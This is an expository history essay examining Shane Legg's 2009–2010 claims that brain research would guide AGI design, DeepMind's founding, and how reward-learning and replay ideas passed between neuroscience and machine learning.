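# Shane Legg's blog prediction that neuroscience would supply the algorithms for human-level AI

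## What Legg wrote about the brain and AI in 2009 and 2010

In December 2009 Shane Legg, a New Zealand-born AI researcher then working at a neuroscience institute in London, published a blog post about how and when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of intellectual tasks a human can, would arrive. He argued that brain research was showing AI researchers what a workable design looks like. People who cite the post often reduce this argument to the slogan that neuroscience will supply the algorithms for human-level AI. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

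Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, said that neuroscientists were well on the way to explaining how the brain learns from reward, and that AGI designers should take note. He made a very large exception for the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles perception, planning and language, and so does most of what people ordinarily call thinking. He expected neuroscientists to produce almost nothing useful about the cortex for at least five years, and guessed that machine learning would supply what was needed instead.

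An early, approving repost by the Foresight Institute, *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?*, reproduces Legg's paragraph on reward learning but stops just before the one on the cortex, which contains the exception. The one-line entry in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* is closer to the original because it bases the forecast on the work remaining in both neuroscience and AI.

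### Background

Legg came to neuroscience late. *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009) recounts that he trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before starting a doctorate in Lugano in 2003. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed so far, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Legg's 2008 thesis belongs to this tradition. In the undated *Interview with Shane Legg* (Despres), he described a super intelligent machine as one that can achieve "a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that does not depend on brains.

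After his doctorate, Legg moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where his supervisor was Peter Dayan, who studies how brains learn from reward. In the interview with Despres, which seems to date from before this move, Legg already expects human-level AI in the mid-2020s, but he places his hopes in recurrent neural networks (networks that feed their own output back in, which lets them handle sequences) and never mentions neuroscience. He told TIME much later that he had formed the forecast while still a software engineer. He therefore already had the date when he found new reasons for it in the neuroscience of 2009, which is some reason to doubt that the date follows from the neuroscience.

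The post leans on one piece of theory throughout. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Its central difficulty is that rewards come late: a chess player may lose on move 40 because of a mistake on move 12. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton invented in the 1980s, as *Big picture of phasic dopamine* notes, gets round this by correcting each prediction with the prediction made one step later. Write V for the total future reward that the learner expects from a situation. After each step the learner computes

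error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. This error is the reward prediction error.

Suppose a rat in a maze values its present position at 4. It takes a step, finds a crumb worth 1, and sees a corridor that it values at 5. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. The step went better than the rat expected, so it raises its value for the earlier position by a fraction of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises from 4 to 4.15. If the rat had found no crumb and a corridor worth only 2, the error would have been 0 + 1.8 − 4 = −2.2, and the value would have fallen. The rat learns at every step instead of waiting until the end of the maze.

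Neuroscientists care about this formula because it seems to describe the firing of certain brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. *Dopamine Bonuses*, a paper Kakade and Dayan wrote at the Gatsby Unit years before Legg arrived there, describes substantial data in favour of the idea that dopamine cells broadcast "a global error signal for reinforcement learning". Legg had this kind of work in mind when he wrote that the brain does temporal difference learning.

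### The argument of the December 2009 post

Legg first concluded from a graph of supercomputer speeds over fifty years that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle to AGI, and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms". He still thought hardware mattered, because faster machines help researchers search for algorithms and let inefficient algorithms succeed where only efficient ones would have worked before. He mentioned a paper in which graphics cards sped up the training of large neural networks about a hundredfold.

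A year among neuroscientists had persuaded Legg that the brain is "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He described a system that forms abstractions at several levels for perception and action, with separate machinery for timing movements precisely and reinforcement learning underlying all of it. He credited the reinforcement learner with many features that an engineer might also want, including internal rewards for informative cues, a way of tracking uncertainty and change in the environment, and mechanisms that seemed to reward the growth of conceptual knowledge. He thought that a bare outline of what AGI designers ought to know would fill a twenty-page journal paper. Someone had suggested that he write it with Gatsby colleagues, but he had too much else to do.

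Legg's evidence that reinforcement learning in the human brain was nearly solved came from leading experts. He asked whether they would understand it within ten years, and the reply was "yes, in fact we already have a pretty good idea how it works". They were judging the prospects of their own field, so they may have been somewhat too optimistic. In the same paragraph, Legg also reported that the evidence pointed to three different mechanisms at once.

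- In an actor-critic system, one component (the critic) learns the values of situations, and its errors train another component (the actor) that chooses what to do.
- Q-learning attaches a value to each action in each situation. To compute the error, it assumes that the learner will take the best available action next.
- Sarsa also values actions, but computes the error from the action that the learner really does take next.

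All three use a temporal difference error, so the experts could fairly say they knew the outline, but an engineer trying to copy the brain would still have had to choose one of them. Legg thought this would become clearer in a year or so.

Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". He expected experimenters to have far more detailed wiring diagrams soon, but he did not expect wiring alone to explain much. He thought watching the cortex at work would help more, but the instruments for that were poor. Even with good instruments, researchers would still have to turn the recordings into a useful idea of what the cortex computes. He therefore estimated that neuroscientists working on the cortex would not be much use to AGI efforts for five years and probably longer.

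He proposed a way around the problem. He guessed that sometime in the next ten years, machine learning would produce models good enough "to essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". He wanted models that were hierarchical (running from fine detail up to abstract concepts), temporal (following how things change over time) and generative (learning to predict or produce data like those they were trained on). The first candidate he listed was the deep belief network, a many-layered neural network of the mid-2000s. Researchers trained it one layer at a time, so that the first layer learned regularities in the raw data, the second learned regularities in the first layer's output, and so on. He also named slow feature analysis, which extracts properties of the data that change slowly, such as the presence of a dog in a video whose pixels change constantly. Another candidate, liquid computation,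 sends the input through a network with fixed connections and trains only the part that reads out the result.

The plan needed only something that did the same work as the cortex, not an understanding of how the cortex does it. The cortex step was also the least supported in the post. Legg had a year of reading and the word of specialists to support what he wrote about reward learning, but what he wrote about the cortex was a guess, and he said he hoped to spend most of the next year looking into the question.

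Al Fin, in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog response from the same month, quoted the passage on the cortex and called it the best part, but rejected its premise. Al Fin wrote that human intelligence is not algorithmic and that the cortex is complex and often chaotic, so talk of finding "the right algorithms" misleads from the start. The response gives no argument for this beyond the complexity itself, and computers can model many complex, chaotic systems, such as the weather, tolerably well. More usefully, Al Fin also asked which parts of the brain matter for intelligence, and whether a designer can leave out things like the hormones or the blood supply. That question is less pressing for Legg's plan for the cortex, which doesn't involve copying it, but remains open for anyone following the brain's example elsewhere.

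### Why hints should matter

One of the readers who pressed Legg in the comments had gone through a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI except one new idea from research on the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. Legg answered with examples, including reinforcement learning. People had assured him for years that AGI would owe nothing to it, but the brain relies on it, and Legg took this as "a good hint to AGI designers" that it could belong in a working design. As such hints accumulate, he wrote, the space in which we know a working design to exist "contracts exponentially".

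Any true statement about how the brain works applies to at least one successful design, the brain itself, whereas a researcher's hunch may rule out every design that would have worked.

The word "exponentially" makes the progress sound faster than it is, though. If a complete AGI design comes down to 1,000 yes-or-no choices, there are 2 to the power of 1,000 possible designs, and each hint that settles one choice halves the number left. Twenty hints cut the number about a millionfold but leave 980 choices to make. Because the number of designs is exponential in the number of choices, it shrinks exponentially even though each hint removes only one choice. The calculation also assumes that the hints are independent, but "the brain uses temporal difference learning" and "the brain computes reward prediction errors" are nearly the same hint.

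A hint can also steer people away from an easier answer. Wood (2010), in *AI*, repeats an analogy from the writer J. Storrs Hall, that birds are immensely complicated, yet working aeroplanes have far fewer moving parts. Someone who tried to design a flying machine by collecting facts about birds would end up with something birdlike instead of the simpler aeroplane.

A hint from the brain is useful only if someone can turn it into an algorithm that AI researchers don't already have. Legg's examples meet these two conditions unevenly. Temporal difference learning fails the second, because AI researchers had been using it for two decades, and Legg himself listed algorithms for it among his interests in the interview with Despres. The evidence from the brain did give researchers a reason to take the method seriously as a route to AGI. That helps in a field with many methods and few people, but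 it is guidance on which method to pursue rather than a new algorithm.

The internal rewards for informative cues are a more awkward case for Legg's prediction, because the algorithms went from machine learning to neuroscience. Dopamine cells sometimes respond to things that bring no reward, which the simple theory does not predict. Kakade and Dayan explained these responses with two ideas that machine learning researchers had already worked out: exploration bonuses, which give a learner extra reward for trying what it has not tried lately, and shaping bonuses, which reward progress without changing which behaviour is best in the end. An AGI designer who read the result as a hint from the brain would have been getting back an idea that machine learning already had.

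Legg's best example is probably the brain's use of two ways of choosing actions, which he had covered in a blog post some months before. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and takes the one with the highest value. A model-based learner keeps a map of how the world works and uses it to simulate where each action would lead. Someone driving home by habit is making model-free choices. If they hear on the radio that the bridge is closed, their stored values will be out of date until they have sat in the traffic a few times, whereas a driver with a map can replan at once but has to think to do it. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) presents the two as separate systems in the brain that run qualitatively different algorithms, both aimed at finding the best course of action.

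Machine learning had both methods in 2009. The hint from the brain was to combine them and switch between them. An engineer could turn this into a rule by using whichever system is likely to be more accurate, which means habit where experience is plentiful and planning where it is scarce. But researchers had barely begun to study how the brain builds its map and searches through it, which is what an engineer would have most needed to know.

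By Legg's own account, the cortex failed the first half of the test, because nobody knew how to get an algorithm out of the wiring diagrams that were coming.

So in almost all of his examples, neuroscience provided support for an algorithm that AI already had, rather than a new one. Legg's reading list for newcomers fits this pattern. Along with Dayan's papers on dopamine, he recommended the standard reinforcement learning textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's papers on deep belief networks. When a reader asked whether that counted as theoretical neuroscience, Legg said he had taken the request to cover machine learning as well. He also didn't think the hints added up to a design. When another commenter posted a plan for building AGI, Legg replied that there were "still some serious mountains to be climbed" in how key parts would work.

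Legg did not expect the same help from cognitive science, the study of the mind through behaviour and models of thought. Carl Shulman, who was disputing the confidence of Legg's forecast, pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with expertise in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed strongly with it. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that Tenenbaum's background was in cognitive science, which was unlikely to help AGI much. When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he had read, Legg admitted that he had not read a lot. People had once sent him a few example papers, which struck him as shaky and speculative, "almost like philosophy rather than science". This is weak evidence for dismissing a discipline, and the dismissal fits poorly with the argument from hints. Facts about how people think describe a system that works, just as facts about dopamine do. If they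 narrow the search less, it must be because they are harder to turn into algorithms, which Legg did not argue.

### Other statements from the same months

Around New Year 2010 Legg published *The Teenies*, a set of predictions for the coming decade. He wrote that by 2020 there would be a rough high-level sketch of how the brain works, with some processes understood quite well but probably still not the cortex. He also expected more groups to start AGI projects because of faster computers, better machine learning algorithms and a better understanding of the brain's architecture. He wanted the brain's design principles, and in the comments he set aside whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software in fine physical detail. He thought the hardware for emulation might exist in 15 to 25 years, but he did not expect scanners to be able to measure basic things such as the strength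 of the connections between neurons.

Legg gave a talk that was darker in tone on 31 October 2009 in London, to about fifty people at a meeting of UKH+, a group interested in the future of technology. The brain was a smaller part of the programme than one might expect from the December post. Legg's abstract, which Wood published in advance, lists seven topics, most of them on the theory of intelligence and AIXI, and the brain appears as a question: "Can the brain tell us anything useful for building an AI?"

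In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009), David Wood, who chaired the meeting, described the last slide. It made three assumptions about the early 2020s: desktop computers would reach a petaflop, or 10^15 calculations a second; researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks; and they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. For the third, Legg cited the same sort of expert testimony as in the post, along with new genetically modified mice that let experimenters switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off.

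He drew two conclusions from these. Many groups would be working on "brain-like AGI architectures", and some would get results promising enough to get them time on the supercomputers of the day, which would be a thousand times faster than the desktops. An algorithm almost at human level would then suddenly get a thousand times more computing power. Meanwhile there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", meaning no worked-out way to make sure that an AI stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

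Wood's account is second-hand and a little muddled technically. He writes of algorithms that "explain and replicate" deep belief networks, which is odd, because a deep belief network is already something that researchers build. He also lists restricted Boltzmann machines, the two-layer networks that researchers stack to make one, under the brain's reward learning. The outline is still clear enough, and it matches the December post, in which machine learning would supply the layered models and neuroscience would supply the reward system. The warning does not appear in the post. Given that slide, "Let's hope that he's right" reads as more than politeness towards Tenenbaum.

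In March 2010 Legg spoke on the subject at an Oxford seminar. The abstract, in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), is the mildest version of his argument. According to the abstract, the brain still holds many mysteries, but the parts now understood suggest the outline of a system architecture that offers "useful design insights" for AGI. The abstract contains no date for AGI and no promise of algorithms.

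He was bolder in conversation. At a London meetup of readers of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, he said that reverse engineering a mind was turning out to be much easier than people had expected. Researchers did not need to work at the level of single neurons, he said, because the functional units are groups of neurons, which run algorithms that an AI researcher would recognise. But AI researchers already have the algorithms they recognise. One person who discussed the case with him in detail raised what seemed significant objections and did not get answers to all of them. That listener also wanted probabilities for the claim that brain-inspired AI would arrive so soon. Another forum member, who had not heard Legg's full case, thought it sounded like a hopeful modeller looking for funding. A third proposed estimating the speed of the research by counting the people who study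 lasting changes in the brain, such as stronger connections and new neurons, and suspected that far fewer people studied these than studied the brain's short-term workings.

The argument lacked an estimate of how long the search would take, since a hint may narrow the search without indicating how long the rest of it will take. Wood faced the same problem in January 2010. A few days after linking to Legg's graph of supercomputer speeds, he conceded that hardware trends could not settle when AGI would come. That would require an estimate of progress in software. He knew of none and asked his readers to tell him if they did.

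## What the record shows about DeepMind's founding pitch

Eight months after the December post, Legg was in San Francisco looking for money to build AGI. His two partners were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a recent doctorate in neuroscience, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. Their company, DeepMind, drew on neuroscience from the start, but the documents of the time give little evidence that its pitch grew out of Legg's blog. In them, Hassabis makes the neuroscience pitch, and he promises more than Legg had on his blog.

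### The Singularity Summit, August 2010

Hassabis spoke on 14 August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, perhaps suddenly. Two days earlier, he had explained his plans in The Kurzweil Library's interview *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He said he had turned from the narrow AI of his games to AGI in 2005, and had started a doctorate because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint".

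He wanted the brain's algorithms and did not much care how neurons, synapses and chemicals carry them out. His main example was the step from perception to concepts, such as getting from the sight of streets and buildings to the idea of a city. He said machine learning had no good algorithm for this, so he and his colleagues at University College London were looking for the brain's method with brain imaging and single-cell recordings. They planned to "implement these algorithms in an AGI system", though the silicon version might work quite differently from the brain's. He ruled out whole-brain emulation, which he thought was at least 50 years from producing AGI.

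Like Hassabis, Legg wanted design principles and had set emulation aside. But in his December post, Legg expected machine learning to fill the gap in what neuroscience could explain about the cortex. Hassabis wanted neuroscience to fill a gap in machine learning, the formation of abstract concepts from perception, which is largely the cortex's job. The idea that neuroscience will supply the algorithms therefore fits Hassabis in 2010 better than it fits Legg.

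Hassabis gave the example of HMAX, a visual recognition system from Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, which he named as the state of the art. HMAX is modelled on a theory of the visual cortex. One layer detects simple features such as edges, and the next keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so the system can still detect a shape that has moved a little. Further layers repeat these two steps with more complicated features. HMAX is a usable algorithm that came from research on the cortex, and it predates Legg's December post. But it only covers vision, and Hassabis was still looking for the part that forms concepts.

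Hal Hodson describes the talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", in detail in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. Hassabis began with two approaches that he thought had failed or would fail. The first was symbolic AI, in which researchers try to write down the rules of thought by hand. He considered the brain too subtle for that. The second was copying the brain's physical networks, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought it was the wrong level to work at, like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He proposed to work in between, on the general methods by which the brain processes information. He told the audience that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and that AI systems should do something similar.

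Legg's own talk at the summit was about measuring intelligence. Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post by someone in the audience, calls it the most interesting of the conference. Legg presented an Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, an automatic test that could run an AI program through more than a thousand environments. It builds on a definition from his earlier work with Hutter:

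intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts for about a thousandth as much. Nobody can compute the full sum, so the test uses a sample. Legg tried the test on a cut-down version of AIXI that real computers can run, and said he had done a good deal of the work in the previous week.

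The test has nothing to do with brains, but Legg had spoken about them in Oxford that March, so he was still interested in the subject. Perhaps he left it to Hassabis. Anyone in the hall who came away thinking that neuroscience was the way to AGI probably got the idea from Hassabis.

### Thiel's investment

The talk was also a way to reach Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley investor who funded the summit. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and his real aim was to get one minute with Thiel. Business Insider, relaying a *New York Times* account, reports that Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess, so he remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson puts the investment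 at £1.4 million of the £2 million raised, roughly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time.

Legg has a larger part in *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, which is based on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. According to millicosm's retelling in *Book Review*, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced them both to Thiel. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping to make the connection. All of these accounts are later recollections, but they can all be true, since someone may have introduced Hassabis to Thiel and Hassabis would still have needed a good opening line.

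Thiel had his own reasons to listen. Hodson reports that at the previous year's summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, says Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was such a contrarian bet, but by late 2012 he would not invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Nobody in these accounts credits an argument about the brain with persuading him.

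Legg had already described how he thought such money should be spent in an August 2009 blog post, *Funding safe AGI*. In it he criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded. His impression from outside was that the institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce something safe. Legg thought that "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that worked like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams, dropping those that stalled and taking on others with new ideas. General work on safety would continue in the background until one team made serious progress, when the priority would become making that team's design as safe as possible.

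Backing several teams makes sense if nobody knows which algorithms will work, which was still Legg's position in December. But the safety researchers would have to work with whichever design won, perhaps in a hurry. A team that loses its funding may also find another backer and carry on without the parent organisation's safety work. The plan works the same way whether or not the teams take ideas from the brain. DeepMind later took the role of one of the teams, not the parent organisation.

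### The 2012 exchange in *Nature*

Hassabis described the programme in print in 2012, in a *Nature* feature on brains and machines that marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. He and Brooks took opposite sides. Hassabis appeared as a neuroscientist at University College London and did not mention DeepMind, which was by then more than a year old, but his short piece is the clearest public statement of what he was trying to do.

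Hassabis thought neuroscience could help AI in two ways. Brain structures might inspire new algorithms, and he gave the examples of grid cells, which help animals navigate, and the layers of cells that process vision. Findings about the brain might also make it more plausible that an existing algorithm belongs in a general AI system. The second way is almost the same as Legg's argument from hints. The first is more demanding, but it interested Hassabis most. He wanted AI researchers to run neuroscience experiments themselves, on questions such as how people acquire concepts. He argued that knowing this would let them tie the symbols in an artificial language to what a machine perceives.

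Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the exchange between neuroscience and computing had become circular. Turing based his 1936 model of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of neurons as logic circuits, and computational neuroscientists later treated the brain as a computer. Engineers were now proposing to model computers on an account of the brain that was itself based on computers. Brooks doubted that this would be enough. Living things respond to varied stimuli over long periods, and their responses change the surroundings that produce the next stimuli. He thought Turing's mathematics might not capture this.

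This criticism fairly applies to the Excel comparison, which assumes that the brain has software to find. The biologist Dennis Bray objected to the same assumption elsewhere in the feature, writing that mind and brain are not separate in the way a program and a machine are. But a model with a circular history can still be right. Brooks did not offer a replacement, and only hoped that somebody brave would find one. Engineers can also test an algorithm by running it, whatever metaphor led them to it.

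Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist and co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, raised a more practical difficulty. Signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a processor, and the brain compensates by doing a great deal in parallel. Computers have fast clocks and almost unlimited memory, so they are better suited to brute force and learning from enormous sets of examples. Mobileye's pedestrian detector had learned from millions of pictures, far more than a person needs. If Shashua is right, some features of the brain exist to cope with slow signals, and a designer who copies them will be working around a problem that computers don't have. He still expected AI to advance "in leaps and bounds" if researchers came to understand thinking at the level of algorithms.

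### Who influenced whom

When Hassabis chose neuroscience in 2005, Legg was still a doctoral student under Hutter. Hassabis's well-known research on memory then found that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences, though Hodson notes that Australian researchers questioned the finding in 2018. So Hassabis had spent several years of his career studying the brain before Legg wrote anything about it on his blog.

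The timing of the pitch also counts against the December post as its source. If Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the August 2010 summit, he began about four months before the post appeared. "A year" is a round number from a later account, and Legg could have made the same points to him in conversation. But the influence could equally have run the other way, since Hassabis may have been one of the neuroscientists who persuaded Legg. Both men also held posts at the Gatsby Unit, where they could have picked up the same ideas from the same colleagues. If Hassabis had taken his case from Legg, he would probably have taken the large exception for the cortex too. Instead, he put his hopes more or less where Legg had told people not to look. This evidence fits a shared outlook with a real disagreement better than it fits borrowing.

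Accounts of how Hassabis and Legg met differ. According to tianpan.co (2026), an unofficial summary of Mallaby's biography, they met at the Gatsby Unit in 2009. It credits Hassabis with the scientific framework drawn from neuroscience and Legg with the concern about safety. The biography also traces their bond to a lecture Legg gave that year on the dangers of AI. His Halloween talk in London fits that description, though nobody has identified it as the lecture. Both accounts may be true, since colleagues attend each other's lectures. If the lecture drew Hassabis in, Legg first impressed him with a warning about AI, and the two found that they shared an interest in the brain.

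In 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis brings up Legg's old blog posts because they predicted when AGI would arrive. He says that the founders used to extrapolate progress in computing power and algorithms, and that they expected the work to take about 20 years. He does not connect the posts with neuroscience. He may misremember who said what after sixteen years, but if Legg's blog did contribute to the founders' case, the timetable is the part they most likely used.

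The original business plan might show how large a part neuroscience played in DeepMind's pitch, but no text of it appears to be public. The closest available source is Hassabis's description of it in a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) introduces. He says the plan he took to British venture capitalists in 2010 was literally two steps: "solve intelligence", then use it to solve everything else. He recalls that people were quite confused. He also says he had studied neuroscience partly for algorithmic ideas, as he told his interviewer in 2010. Google DeepMind's website lists neuroscience as one of several fields the young company brought together, along with machine learning, engineering, mathematics, simulation and computing infrastructure. Neither description indicates how much of the plan was about the brain.

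## Where the algorithms of modern AI came from

Neuroscience can help AI by giving engineers an algorithm they lacked. It can also encourage them to persist with one they already have, which is what most of Legg's hints did. Sometimes AI helps neuroscience instead. Histories of the subject tend not to distinguish these cases, partly because the same people often worked in both fields.

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, makes the fullest case for neuroscience. Like Legg, it argues that few of the many possible designs for intelligence would work, so it makes sense to study the brain, which we know does. It credits brain research with contributing to both deep learning and reinforcement learning. But it uses "neuroscience" in "the widest possible sense", which includes psychology. Much of the history it covers is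 about psychologists observing animals and modelling human thought, and Legg did not think much of cognitive science in 2009.

### Reward learning

Temporal difference learning began with experiments on behaviour. Leon Kamin showed in the late 1960s that if a rat has learned that a light means food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists concluded that animals learn from surprise. The rat already expected food when it saw the light, so it had no prediction error to learn from.

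Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea into an equation in 1972. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that the Rescorla-Wagner model did not represent time within a trial. It also couldn't explain how a cue that has appeared only with another cue, never with food, can make an animal expect food. Sutton and Barto's algorithm could explain this, because it learns from a rise in expected reward as well as from reward itself. The US National Science Foundation dates this step to 1981.

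None of this required looking inside a brain. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, linked the temporal difference algorithm to recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys. (Dayan later supervised Legg.) In these recordings, a monkey learns to touch a lever when a light comes on, and gets a drop of juice. At first its dopamine cells fire when the juice arrives. After some days of training, they fire at the light instead and no longer respond to the juice. If the juice fails to come, their firing drops below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded cells behaved this way. The temporal difference error follows the same pattern.

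ACM, the computing society that gave Sutton and Barto its Turing Award, lists neuroscience among the inspirations for reinforcement learning, along with psychology and cognitive science. Of these, psychology is the best-supported source of temporal difference learning. Schultz and his co-authors themselves trace the algorithm to data on animal behaviour.

Legg's hint was still good advice. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to follow instructions and work through problems, though often in versions less like the dopamine theory. The method behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 (2025), for example, scores a batch of answers to the same question against one another. It doesn't learn values, so it has no temporal difference error.

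### The Atari system and replay

DeepMind's first famous system combined reinforcement learning with a deep neural network. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) described a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. A convolutional network, which looks for small visual patterns wherever they appear in an image, used the last few frames to compute a value for each joystick action. The program usually took the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. It then computed its error using the Q-learning rule, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, and adjusted the whole network to reduce that error.

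Using the same settings in all 49 games, the program reached at least three quarters of a professional games tester's score in 29 of them. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to take many actions before the first reward.

Much of the program's success came from replay. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order keeps adjusting to whatever is on the screen. The program therefore stored its recent experience and learned from random samples of it. In Breakout, it scored about 317 with replay and about 10 without.

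Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory "directly inspired" experience replay. In the theory they mean, the hippocampus stores an experience after a single exposure, then replays it during sleep or rest so that the cortex can absorb it gradually. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay to machine learning in 1992 for a practical reason: trial and error is expensive, so a robot should learn from each attempt more than once. DeepMind's 2013 workshop paper on the Atari system credits Lin and justifies replay on statistical grounds. The 2015 version adds the description of replay as biologically inspired.

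Even so, Hassabis was already talking about replay during sleep at the Singularity Summit in 2010, and he may well have pushed the team towards it. Most likely, neuroscience gave DeepMind a reason to take an existing method seriously. The theory of memory also owes something to machine learning, since its proponents were trying to explain how a brain avoids a known fault of artificial networks, which tend to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones.

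A lesser-known system is a better example of neuroscience supplying the method. In 2007 Máté Lengyel and Dayan argued that an animal with little experience of a place should repeat what worked last time, using a fast memory system like the hippocampus. DeepMind turned this into a program that stores game situations with the best result that followed each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored ones and averages their results. Early in training it learned much faster than the standard Atari system, as the theory had predicted, but it remained a specialised technique.

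### What AI taught neuroscience about dopamine

Standard temporal difference learning predicts the average reward. In 2017 DeepMind researchers found that their game-playing programs did better if they learned how likely each possible reward was. A simple way to do this is to run many predictors side by side, with some reacting more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones.

Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance. A predictor that gives equal weight to rewards above and below its prediction settles at 5. An optimistic predictor, which gives three times the weight to rewards above its prediction, settles at 7.5, because a gain of 2.5, counted three times, balances a loss of 7.5. A pessimistic predictor, which gives three times the weight to rewards below its prediction, settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 would then be lower than the optimistic prediction and higher than the pessimistic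 one.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for the same thing in recordings of mice from a Harvard laboratory. The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The dopamine cells switched from firing below their baseline to firing above it at different amounts, whereas the standard theory predicts about the same amount for every cell. When the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 cells fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Cells that reacted more strongly to better-than-expected rewards also tended to switch at higher amounts, as the distributional theory requires.

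The sample was small, at forty cells, and most came from different sessions, so some of the variation might have reflected the animals' mood that day. The team compared the variation with the mice's licking and found no link. The pattern also held within the mouse that supplied the most cells. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) have since studied the question in the striatum, a region that receives the dopamine signal, in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*.

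Neuroscientists gained more from the result than AI engineers did, because AI research gave them a hypothesis they had not thought to test. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), DeepMind's own account, says the result "validates" the AI method because the brain already uses it. That may be right, but the engineers already had years of Atari scores as evidence that the method worked.

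### Whether the picture cleared up

Legg expected it to become clear within a year or so whether the brain uses actor-critic, Q-learning or Sarsa, but it still hasn't. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning* recounts that some recordings had favoured Sarsa and others Q-learning. Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013), in *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity*, described the interpretations as contradictory. In 2017, *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* called the form of the brain's algorithm "a major open question".

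The algorithms are hard to tell apart because they mostly make the same predictions. They differ when an animal picks the action it values less, since only Sarsa's prediction depends on the action actually taken. A 2024 study, *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, produced such trials by changing the rule after mice had learned which way to respond to cues, so that the previously wrong choice became correct for some of them. On trials when the mice made that choice, the cue triggered less dopamine than on other trials, as Sarsa predicts. But the task gave the mice little reason to explore, which may have favoured Sarsa, and the study describes the wider evidence as mixed. A year later, *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* argued for off-policy learning, the family that includes Q-learning.

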